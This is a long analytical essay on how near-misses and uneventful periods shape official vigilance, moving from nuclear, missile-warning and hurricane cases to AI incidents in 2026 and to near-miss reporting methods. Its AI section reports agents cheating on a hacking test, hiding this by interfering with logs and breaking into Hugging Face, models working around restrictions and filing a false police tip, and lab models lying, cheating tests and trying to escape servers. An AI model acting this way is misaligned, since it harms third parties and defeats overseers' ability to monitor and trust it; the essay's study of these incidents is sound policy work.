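In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and somebody noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could well have damaged the fuel. The company did not pass the warning on to the operators of its other reactors.

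One of these was Three Mile Island, where a relief valve also stuck open in March 1979. The operators again cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Around 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and its cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island drew a large response. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. The Option Space describes how the Kemeny report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training, emergency planning and the design of controls. Within nine months of the accident, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012, though many utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident because of rising costs and weak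 demand.

The two accidents began with the same fault and the same error, under the same regulator, and 18 months apart, so few historical comparisons are closer. One caused no damage, and the people who understood it worked for a company that would have had to admit a problem with its product. The other wrecked a reactor, and the national press covered it as it happened.

Kemeny's commission wrote that after years in which nuclear plants had hurt no member of the public, the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". It thought this explained why the industry and its regulator had missed steps that could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident also changed incentives. Every utility with a reactor now knew that a bad accident at another company's plant might close its own, so it had a reason to want other companies' plants inspected.

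### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system at the American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar produced more false warnings.

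These alarms soon became public, and the Senate looked into them. The military moved its software testing to a separate site and changed how the computers checked their messages. Nobody negotiated a treaty, and both countries kept missiles ready to launch within minutes.

For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records and found many close calls unknown to the public. On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, test data again caused a false warning of an attack. Sagan argues that military organizations learn poorly from such events, partly because the people who know most about a failure are often those who would be blamed for it.

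In the Soviet Union, secrecy went further. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system signalled the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, which had been triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, so until then neither voters nor foreign governments could press for changes in response.

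*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by Patricia Lewis and colleagues at the think tank Chatham House, collects 13 cases of near nuclear use, several of which ended well because one person used good judgment. An official could fairly reply that duty officers are there to use such judgment, and that the 1979 alarm was evidence of a weak computer but a sound procedure, since the cross-checks worked. But 13 safe endings can't show that the procedures are good enough. If each case had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear use, all 13 would still end safely about 25% of the time. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only chances above about 21% per case.

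### Hurricane Ivan and New Orleans

In September 2004, Hurricane Ivan seemed to be heading for New Orleans. Hundreds of thousands of people left, many after hours in traffic jams, and then the storm turned east and came ashore in Alabama. Two months later, the sociologist Shirley Laska wrote in an article that if the storm had hit the city, water from Lake Pontchartrain would have topped the levees and filled New Orleans, where some 120,000 residents had no car. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people.

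Louisiana officials did learn from Hurricane Ivan. They rewrote their plan for using both sides of the motorways for outbound traffic, and more than a million people got out before Katrina. But the authorities still had no adequate way to move people without cars, and several floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the height they were designed to hold.

Ivan had strained the roads, and they worked better the next time. It never tested the floodwalls, so it gave engineers no new reason to distrust them. The state could also redraw a traffic plan in a few months, while strengthening the levees would have taken years and a great deal of federal money.

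Officials probably did not think New Orleans was safe before Hurricane Katrina. In July 2004, federal, state and local agencies had rehearsed for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded the city and killed more than 60,000 people. FEMA later postponed some of the follow-up work for lack of money. Some residents may have stayed for Katrina because evacuating for Hurricane Ivan had proved unnecessary, but surveys after earlier hurricanes found little sign that false alarms had this effect.

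### What separated the cases

| Close call | Did the public know? | Visible damage | Was a remedy ready? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Yes | Little | Yes | Hotline and test ban |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | Hardly | None | Yes | No effective warning to other plants |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | A wrecked reactor | Partly | New rules and an inspection body |
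| False warning of attack, 1979 | Yes | None | Yes, for the computers | Technical repairs |
| Petrov's false alarm, 1983 | Not until the 1990s | None | Unclear | No public response |
| Hurricane Ivan, 2004 | Yes | Little in New Orleans | For traffic, not for levees | A better evacuation plan |

Publicity seems necessary for a large response but not sufficient, as the false warning of 1979 and Hurricane Ivan show. Visible damage helps, though governments acted after the Cuban crisis, which caused very little. Having a remedy ready appears to affect what governments do more than whether they act. In 1979 and 2004, officials fixed what was cheap to fix and left the larger danger mostly unchanged.

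How a government responds to a close call also depends on who experiences it. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened themselves and had the power to act, while Petrov and the radar operators in New Jersey could only report to superiors, who had reasons to treat the matter as a technical fault.

International agreements seem to need more than a severe accident. The Option Space contrasts Chernobyl, whose fallout crossed borders in 1986 and led to two binding conventions within five months, with the 2011 Fukushima accident, which had the same severity rating but produced only a non-binding plan. In 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and led to no treaty.

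Six cases are too few to separate these causes, and they are not a fair sample. People remember Ivan because of Katrina, Davis-Besse because of Three Mile Island, and the burnt O-rings because of Challenger. Suppose governments have 100 close calls, respond well to 80 and ignore 20. If a good response cuts the chance of a later disaster from 20% to 2%, about four disasters will follow the 20 ignored close calls and one or two will follow the other 80. A historian who starts from the disasters will find that governments ignored the warning before about 70% of them, even though they ignored only 20% of all close calls.

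The Cuban crisis may be subject to the opposite bias, because it is famous partly for the agreements that followed it. The studies of flood insurance and disaster spending are less prone to this kind of bias because they covered thousands of communities, whether or not another disaster followed. To study close calls in the same way, a researcher would have to list them as they happen, before anyone knows what will follow.

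## Whether years without an AI disaster lower officials' concern

Some researchers think that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or permanently escape human control, and others consider this far-fetched. No such disaster has happened. If officials respond to uneventful periods as volunteers in experiments do, their concern should have fallen after chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, whether or not the danger fell too. The AI incidents of 2026 offer a way to test this, because observers can record how officials react before anyone knows whether a disaster will follow.

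### How quiet years might reassure officials

Everyday use of AI is the most direct way for officials to become less concerned. A minister who has a chatbot summarize briefing papers may see hundreds of harmless results a year. In the experiments on repeated choice, people with that kind of experience took the risky option more often, even when they knew the odds. Rehberger similarly criticizes companies that mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. But summarizing briefing papers reveals almost nothing about what a model would do with control of a computer network.

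Failed predictions could work like false alarms. An official who heard in 2023 that AI was about to become uncontrollable, and then saw nothing happen, may trust the next warning less, even if it comes from someone else and concerns a different system.

Small incidents can also reassure people if the AI involved looks clumsy. When a chatbot cheats on a programming test so crudely that its makers notice at once, an official may conclude that such systems are too inept to be dangerous, which would make the incident a resilient near-miss.

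Years without an AI disaster are reason for some reassurance. Suppose that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an official thought the annual risk of an AI catastrophe was equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The chance of having no catastrophe in the three and a half years to spring 2026 is 69% if the annual risk is 10%, and 97% if it is 1%. The official's belief in the 10% figure should therefore fall from 50% to 42%. However, few of the people who feared AI thought that the systems of 2022 could cause a catastrophe. They expected the risk to grow as the systems improved, so the early years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about how large the risk will become.

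### Sacks and Vance in 2025

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on social media that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the full post with approval. Sacks argued that pessimists had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another, though he added that "this could change". He did not base his argument on the lack of a disaster.

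A failed prediction should count against the people who made it, but how much depends on when they expected the event. Suppose that at the start of 2023 an official saw a 50% chance of a rapid AI take-off at some point. If the official expected it within four years, with every date equally likely, two and a half years without one should lower that chance to 27%. Over a twenty-year period, the chance should fall only to 47%.

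The take-off that Sacks described also requires AI that can do most of the work of improving AI. In the same post, he wrote that models still needed heavy prompting and that people had to check their output, so by his own account the conditions for a take-off did not yet exist. His evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that no single company was pulling far ahead of the others. That conclusion offers little reassurance about dangers that several companies' models could pose at once.

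At an AI summit in Paris that February, J.D. Vance, the American vice president, had said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and that such conferences tended to be "too risk-averse" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He gave an economic reason, warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Fortune, 2025). In a speech the following month, he granted that "there are risks" but argued that China would not pass up the chance to use AI against its rivals (The American Presidency Project).

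These statements support the hypothesis only weakly, less than one would expect. Sacks pointed to a failed prediction, which is one way quiet years might reassure people. Vance appealed to growth and competition, and did not say the danger was small.

In Paris, Vance also said that "AI safety" had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, and that he had come to talk about opportunity. He and Sacks took office in January 2025, so their views do not show that anyone in government became less worried over two years without a disaster. They may have held different views from the people they replaced.

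### The case for reassurance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better argument that years of experience with AI should reassure people. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at that earlier stage.

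If they are right, years of AI use are a series of tests with gradually rising stakes. Passing those tests would be much better evidence than the mere absence of a disaster.

The argument holds only if early tests put little at risk and organizations wait for good results before giving a system more important work. Both conditions became harder to meet in 2026.

### The complacency argument

Six speakers on the Lex Fridman interview podcast argued that people fail to take the danger of AI seriously, partly because there has been no catastrophe, and that this delays safeguards. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) report this in *Why They Disagree*, for which they used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Twelve speakers raised a different worry, that humans would lose control of a superintelligence with goals of its own. In total,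 the researchers found 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

Two other speakers drew the opposite lesson from the lack of a catastrophe, arguing that nobody can assign a probability to an AI catastrophe because a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. Under that rule, nobody could estimate the chance of anything that has never happened. Yet NASA had never lost a shuttle before 1986, and its engineers still estimated the risk far more accurately than its managers did.

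Koçak and colleagues describe these arguments without testing them, and they studied podcast guests rather than officials. Their broader results suggest why another year without a disaster might do little to settle the debate, since both sides can agree that none has happened yet and still disagree about what that means. When optimists and pessimists disagreed about existential risk, 19% of their basic disagreements concerned present facts, while 66% concerned causes and forecasts.

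Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, argued in an interview that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence would be impossible to control, argued in a separate interview that people can recover from mistakes in computer security but get no second chance with an existential risk. If LeCun is right, a long record of small failures shows people learning to cope, but Yampolskiy's argument implies that the record could look exactly the same until an existential catastrophe.

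### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on their hacking skills. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the incident to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually took part in the break-in. The agents found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide this, including by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack on Hugging Face an "offshoot" of that larger effort.

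OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot", which in AI debates means a limited incident that shows a larger danger and might prompt action. It was also a near-miss if the damage stayed small through luck, rather than because Hugging Face's defences or OpenAI's monitoring stopped the agents early. Painter's account suggests that luck mattered more. The barriers around the test had failed, and the break-in seems to have grown out of the agents cheating on that test, which limited how much harm it was likely to do.

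Some people found the incident much less alarming. In the newsletter essay *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Higgins (2026) argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which then followed a logical path to an outside server. Higgins blames the panic on observers who accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products are. This warning is useful because the industry gains from making its models sound formidable. But days of concealment are hard to describe as merely following an open path, and a leading company's failure to restrict its own agents is itself a reason for concern.

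The break-in also undermines one of the conditions for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that tests reveal dangerous behaviour while little is at stake. This test did reveal dangerous behaviour, but it harmed another company in the process.

More incidents came to light on 9 October, when Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. A small model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", though such a clumsy failure might make people laugh rather than worry.

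These are only the incidents that companies found and disclosed. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, said that policymakers do not know how many incidents have occurred, because companies may never report many of them. If few incidents are on record, the reason could be that few happen or that few are reported. Incident-reporting rules are meant to resolve this uncertainty.

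### How governments responded

On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it had been reckless to keep testing after detecting the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models.

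That week, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), Representative Greg Casar of Texas agreed to sponsor it in the House.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within the month.

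| Response in 2026 | Would it slow AI development? |
|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | Yes, until a regulator set safety rules |
| Hawley's investigation, September | No |
| Van Hollen's request for information, September | No |
| Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas, confirmed in October | Not by themselves |
| California's lawsuit, November | Possibly, if the state wins |
| Burnham's call for an agreement, November | It depends on the terms |
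| European Commission's planned investigations, December | Possibly |

This is a much larger response than one would expect if years of calm had made officials indifferent. The break-in shared features that had helped prompt a response to earlier close calls. The public knew about it, it had an identifiable victim, and the company responsible admitted that it was serious.

The break-in was only one cause of the senators' action. OpenAI disclosed it in July, and the senators acted about six weeks later. Two days before they acted, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. ABC News reported that lawmakers seemed to be responding to his concerns as well. The Federal Trade Commission had already begun its inquiry over the summer, but the senators' timing suggests that a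 credible insider can raise concern even without a new incident.

The response also doesn't show whether officials' concern faded during the quiet years. If concern rises and fades as flood insurance purchases do, it could have faded badly before July and then recovered. It could equally have stayed steady throughout, and the break-in gave officials an occasion to act on it. Only measurements of concern from before July could show which happened.

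### Officials who played the danger down

Some American officials resisted the alarm. In September 2026 Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic", and suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

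Sacks was questioning the motives of the people who raised the alarm. Someone tired of false alarms might react this way, but so might someone who had always opposed regulation. He had already dismissed pessimists a year earlier, so his remarks do not show that an incident, or the lack of one, changed his mind.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is harder to classify. In early October he criticized alarmism that came without solutions, but he also said that AI companies must own their risks and that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). An official who thought the danger negligible would have little reason to negotiate a warning system with a rival, so his complaint about alarmism is probably a poor guide to how concerned he is.

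### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. It was one of the year's most dangerous known AI errors. CNN reported the incident in September, citing four people familiar with it, and Schuler (2026) summarizes the account in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

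An analyst at Special Operations Command had given the chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which went out within the military. Officials found the mistake when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. By then, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

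A military official could fairly say that people checked the evidence and stopped the operation before anyone boarded, but they checked it very late. Until then, the report's familiar format had apparently made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary analysts' work. CNN also found that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

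Whether a safeguard or luck prevented the boarding depends on why the officials took that second look. If the rules required it before any boarding, the military has a working safeguard, though it operates uncomfortably late. If an officer happened to have doubts, the next false report might reach someone who doesn't question it. Neither the Pentagon nor the responsible regional command answered CNN's questions, so outsiders cannot tell which it was.

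Even if the second look was a safeguard, the episode need not be reassuring overall. Suppose an official thinks the military's earlier checks are equally likely to let through 1% or 20% of false reports, and the final check is equally likely to catch 95% or 50% of those that reach it. If a false report then gets past the earlier checks and the final check catches it, the official should put a 66% chance on the final check having the higher catch rate, but a 95% chance on the earlier checks letting through 20% of false reports. The estimated chance that a false report leads to a boarding rises from 2.9% to 3.9%.

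This treats the report about the ship as the only false one. If analysts had produced hundreds of false reports and the earlier checks had caught all the others, one failure would be much less damning. Someone inside the Pentagon could count the false reports.

An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, is a clearer case of a safeguard working. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the September hearing that an AI system had directed an attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Its managers have good reason to trust that precaution, but other utilities should be reassured only if they have also changed theirs. Gaudette said many small and midsize utilities in the United States lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

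The near-boarding is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organizations will wait for proof that AI is reliable before using it where errors are dangerous. A chatbot's conclusion nearly led to an armed confrontation with a nuclear power, although no one had formally decided to trust a chatbot with such a decision. An analyst used a convenient tool, and the report went through normal channels.

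The Pentagon had been pushing its staff to use more AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, although existing principles required its AI systems to be reliable and its personnel to use appropriate judgment.

Some senior officers were more wary. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), an Associated Press report from May, names Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command, as one of them. In August, according to Defense One (2026), Bradley said AI was enabling missions that would have been impossible years ago, but that fakes made with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He may have been thinking of the error in his own command, or he may have been cautious anyway. Either way, voters and most legislators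 could not react to the near-boarding until CNN reported it months later.

### The warning-shot debate

People who fear superintelligence have long disagreed about whether a smaller incident would alert governments to the danger in time. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is pessimistic. By August 2025, AI systems had already lied to their makers, cheated on tests and tried to escape from servers in laboratory experiments. According to the supplement, some people in 2010 had thought that behaviour like this would make the world take notice, but the actual response was "a collective shrug".

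Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation for why AI warning signs cause little alarm resembles the research on near-misses. They argue that each sign appeared in the least worrying form possible. Models tried to escape only occasionally, in contrived situations, and may just have been playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get used to such attempts, so that a slightly more serious one will not be news, and neither will a more competent one after that.

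They also doubt that a clearer disaster would help, because a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survived would probably involve a weaker system, and governments might then blame the terrorists who misused it or the particular flaw that let it fail. Companies might even propose a more intelligent model as the solution. The supplement compares this to Covid-19. Although a laboratory leak was at least a possible cause of the pandemic, governments did not respond by banning the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous.

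On their account, a shock helps mainly when people are already prepared to use it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The Cuban Missile Crisis is also an example, and a more encouraging one.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told the September hearing that "these are our warning shots" and that next time "we may not be so lucky". He also said that AI companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, and recommended independent tests throughout a model's development.

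Officials clearly did not ignore the 2026 incident, so the most pessimistic prediction about warning shots was wrong, at least for an incident of this size. The other prediction, that governments would respond to something narrower than the danger of superintelligence, has been more accurate so far. Hawley's main proposal at the hearing was to make companies pay for damage their systems cause, and California's lawsuit also concerns harm that has already happened. Liability could make companies more careful with any dangerous system, but it is a weak deterrent to a catastrophe that would leave no one alive to sue.

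Sanders and Casar's bill is the main exception, because it directly targets superintelligence. Burnham's call also goes beyond the July incident, since he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. So some officials did draw the larger lesson, though a bill and a speech require much less sacrifice than a pause.

The claim that officials will respond less as they get used to such incidents is harder to judge after only a few months. If it is right, an incident like the Hugging Face attack should draw less official attention in 2027 than it did in 2026. If officials instead learn from these incidents, as airlines learned from some near-misses, their attention should last, because they would now recognize such incidents as a dangerous type.

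### Competition, industry and elections

Officials can believe a danger is serious and still do little about it. At the hearing, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing AI could put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." In January, Sacks had warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

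This argument is about the downside of a precaution, so an official can accept it without thinking AI is safe. In the earlier example of an official who thinks only of their career, halving a 4% chance of a disaster that would do them 100 units of harm was worth 2 units. Suppose the events of July double the official's estimate to 8%. Halving the risk is now worth 4 units, so the official will support a liability law that does this at the expense of 3 units of political damage. A pause that removed the whole risk would be worth 8 units, but the official will still reject it if falling behind China would do 10 units of political damage.

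Officials have responded in much this way. Most of the measures they took or proposed would let development continue at roughly the same speed. If years without a disaster had simply persuaded them that the danger was tiny, they would have less reason to support liability and investigations while rejecting a pause.

The belief about China may be wrong. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked why a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. If he is right, safeguards would put the United States at less of a disadvantage in the race than Peters and Ernst fear. Bessent, in proposing a warning system, also assumes that China has some interest in avoiding accidents.

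Industry pressure and a general reluctance to regulate technology are older causes of inaction than the absence of an AI disaster. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it, and Congress did little to follow up. A bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has also repeatedly stalled, even though children are often harmed online. A lack of visible harm cannot explain that failure, and whatever does explain it probably affects AI bills too.

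Elections, by contrast, gave senators a reason to show concern whatever they privately believed, since the September hearing took place about five weeks before the midterms. That cannot explain everything, because California filed its lawsuit after the vote, and Burnham and the European Commission do not answer to American voters. They may have had other incentives, such as a wish to appear in control of a powerful foreign industry.

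### Public concern without a catastrophe

Almost four years of chatbots without an AI catastrophe had not reassured most Americans by the autumn of 2026. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, 64% of adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

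This counts against the simple hypothesis that years without a disaster leave people unconcerned. It is weaker evidence against the claim that quiet years lower concern somewhat, because both polls followed the July break-in and Coxon's resignation. Concern might have been higher still without the quiet years, or it might have dipped before July and risen again. People also hear about AI from news reports, films and their employers. Those who have never used a dangerous AI system may judge such systems mostly from descriptions, which tend to make people give rare events more weight.

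No survey appears to have asked the same officials, year after year, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Speeches and bills are poor substitutes, because they also reflect what an official thinks voters, companies and foreign rivals will do. A few officials have explained their views in public, which is the closest thing to direct evidence, but none of those quoted here said they had stopped worrying because nothing had happened. A survey that tracked officials' views would need to record when each one took office, so that researchers could distinguish officials who changed their minds from those who replaced someone more worried.

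## Methods for keeping quiet records and near-misses from lowering vigilance

An official who underweights a rare flood needs different help from an agency whose inspection rules have become lax. Repeating the odds may not help either much, because people in the experiments often knew the odds and took the risk anyway. Nuclear regulators, aviation agencies and investment researchers have each developed methods for part of the problem.

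### Recognizing near-misses

The easiest method is to tell people that they were lucky, but it seems weak. Participants who read about the spacecraft that avoided failure by luck still praised its manager, and even after near-misses that alarm them, people mostly just return to their original level of caution.

*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues, 2016) examined whether an organization's safety climate, its staff's shared sense of how much safety matters there, helps people recognize near-misses. According to Design World, the team's research at NASA found that recognition rose when the organization stressed a project's significance, and also when leaders emphasized safety relative to goals such as efficiency.

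A project's importance is not enough to keep its managers vigilant. The shuttle was NASA's most prominent project, and its managers still accepted burnt O-rings and foam strikes. Recognizing a near-miss is also not enough, since Thiokol's engineers recognized the O-ring damage as a warning but could not stop the Challenger launch.

In *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), Madsen suggests that airlines widen the range of near-misses that staff report, and look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts as normal because they happen so often. An agency could apply the second suggestion by comparing its current rules with those of ten years ago and asking what evidence supported each relaxation.

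### Scoring near-misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates how close each serious event came to disaster, so it doesn't have to rely on people's sense of alarm. A review committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method.

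Nuclear plant owners have to report certain events. A contractor screens these reports against fixed criteria, such as whether the plant lost outside power, and drops about 85% of the reports. For those that need a full analysis, NRC analysts use a computer model of the particular plant to work out how the event could have led to core damage.

If the reactor shut down unexpectedly or lost outside power, the analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that such an event ends in core damage. They treat equipment that failed as failed, but equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing. Suppose a plant loses outside power and has two emergency generators, each with a 3% chance of failing independently. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that power returns too late to save the core. With both generators available at the start, the probability of core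 damage is

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000.

If one generator was already broken, the probability is 0.03 × 0.1, or about 1 in 333, even if the other one started. The method guards against outcome bias because the good result doesn't lower the estimate.

When inspectors find broken equipment but nothing else has gone wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of damage to the reactor core while the equipment was broken. A generator that was broken for three months therefore counts for more than one broken for a day.

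An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. If it is at least 1 in 1,000, the event is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC includes it in its reports to Congress. The threshold can be higher for unexpected shutdowns, because the NRC wants to exclude routine ones.

In March 2024 a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant. The reactor shut down automatically, part of the safety equipment lost its outside power, and an emergency generator took over. Operators had to cut the flow of water to the steam generators by hand. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the probability of core damage was 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million for shutdowns, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

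The Davis-Besse plant had a much less visible problem in 2002. Acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about three eighths of an inch thick. The NRC notes that this lining was not meant to hold the vessel together. Nobody was hurt, and the emergency systems never had to start. The analysts combined the corrosion with other faults at the plant and calculated a probability of 6 in 1,000, a thousand times the figure for the Waterford fire.

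In 2024 the programme screened 165 reports, analysed 24 events and identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection instead of a report. It found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. A simple count of near-misses would not have shown that two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as one of the others.

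The NRC takes the lack of an upward trend as a sign that its oversight works. This is better evidence than the lack of a meltdown because it draws on 74 events instead of none. But with so few events, a slow deterioration would be hard to detect. Failures of emergency generators produced 16 precursors in the latest three years, equalling the highest number on record.

The method also depends on somebody having thought of the danger. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry concluded in 1993, and the NRC agreed, that severe corrosion of a reactor lid was unlikely because inspectors would find the leaks first. Lochbaum (2016) recalls in *Rapid Regulator Response* that the NRC announced in April 2002 that Davis-Besse was among the country's top-performing plants, on the same day it reported how far corrosion had cut safety margins there. The figure of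 6 in 1,000 came after the corrosion was discovered. Even in 2024, most of the plant models left out fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts had to judge those risks separately.

### Confidential reports in aviation

An agency can analyse only the near-misses it hears about, and people may hide mistakes if they expect punishment. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how these events led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

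The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) but asked NASA to run it because the FAA recognized that its power to punish would discourage reports, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA removes names and destroys the original reports after processing them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who broke a rule can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, the pilot had no other violation in the past five years, and the report arrives within ten days.

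The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million in total, and NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts based on them, about one for every 280 reports. The system cannot order anyone to fix a problem.

These report counts do not measure how dangerous flying is. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, then rose to 106,087 in 2023. NASA welcomed the 2023 increase as a sign of a healthy safety culture (AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*). That may be right, but more reports could also mean more danger. If officials attribute every rise to better reporting and every fall to safer flying, no change in the total will alert them to a problem.

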